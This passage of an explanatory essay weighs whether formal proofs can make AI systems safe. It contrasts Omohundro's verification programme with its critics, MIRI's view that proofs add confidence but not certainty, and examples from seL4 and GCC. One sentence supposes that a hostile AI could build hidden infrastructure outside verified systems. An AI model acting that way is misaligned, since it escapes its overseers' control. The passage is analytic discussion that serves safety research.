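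With that concession, the two positions are closer than they first appear. Dickson also expects verification to remain useful for finding faults in code, and Omohundro does not claim that anyone can soon prove a DNA sequence harmless. Omohundro is right that securing a computer does not require a model of the human body, but it does require a model of the computer, and the row-hammer and Spectre attacks exploit hardware behaviour that such models omitted. Even if his programme succeeded, a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in some hidden place, a problem he agreed was potentially huge when a reader raised it.

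Hatfield-Dodds objects to world models more generally. He likes formal verification and maintains a widely used testing tool, but he thinks a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time listing possible threats directly. Moving the problem can still be useful, since 1,200 lines of boot code are easier to examine than a whole kernel. The advantage disappears if the world model is larger and harder to understand than the system it is supposed to make safe, as a model of human society would be.

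### More confidence, but not certainty

MIRI concluded in 2013 that a proof can make people more confident in an AI's friendliness but never certain of it. Evidence from software supports this, since proofs nearly eliminated errors in the parts they covered and the remaining failures came from the proofs' premises. MIRI also thought that friendliness would be much harder to specify than security, because it raises philosophical questions that people are bad at answering. If so, most of the remaining risk comes from the specification, and a better proof does little to reduce it.

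MIRI summed up its position by saying that a Friendly AI might work if people prove it correct and "definitely won't work" if they don't. The second claim is stronger than the evidence supports. GCC has no proof of correctness, yet it compiled almost all of two million test programs correctly, and the world depends on many other unproved systems. An AI that rewrites itself a billion times may be different, but that conclusion depends on Yudkowsky's argument about accumulating errors rather than on the record of ordinary software.

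It is also unclear how much assurance a proof provides once one of its premises has failed. Strictly, the theorem then implies nothing about the real system. But if someone turns seL4's device signals back on, violating a premise of its proof, the kernel may well still keep separate programs' memory apart, because much of the proof probably doesn't depend on that setting. Nobody has proved that the separation would hold, and Murray and van Oorschot know of no way to measure how much assurance remains.

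They add that trying to prove something can be valuable even without a finished proof, because it forces people to examine every part of a system. Gavin Lowe found a serious flaw in a well-known network authentication protocol while analysing it formally, many years after its publication. Researchers who tried to prove an AI friendly might likewise learn most from the step they could not complete.
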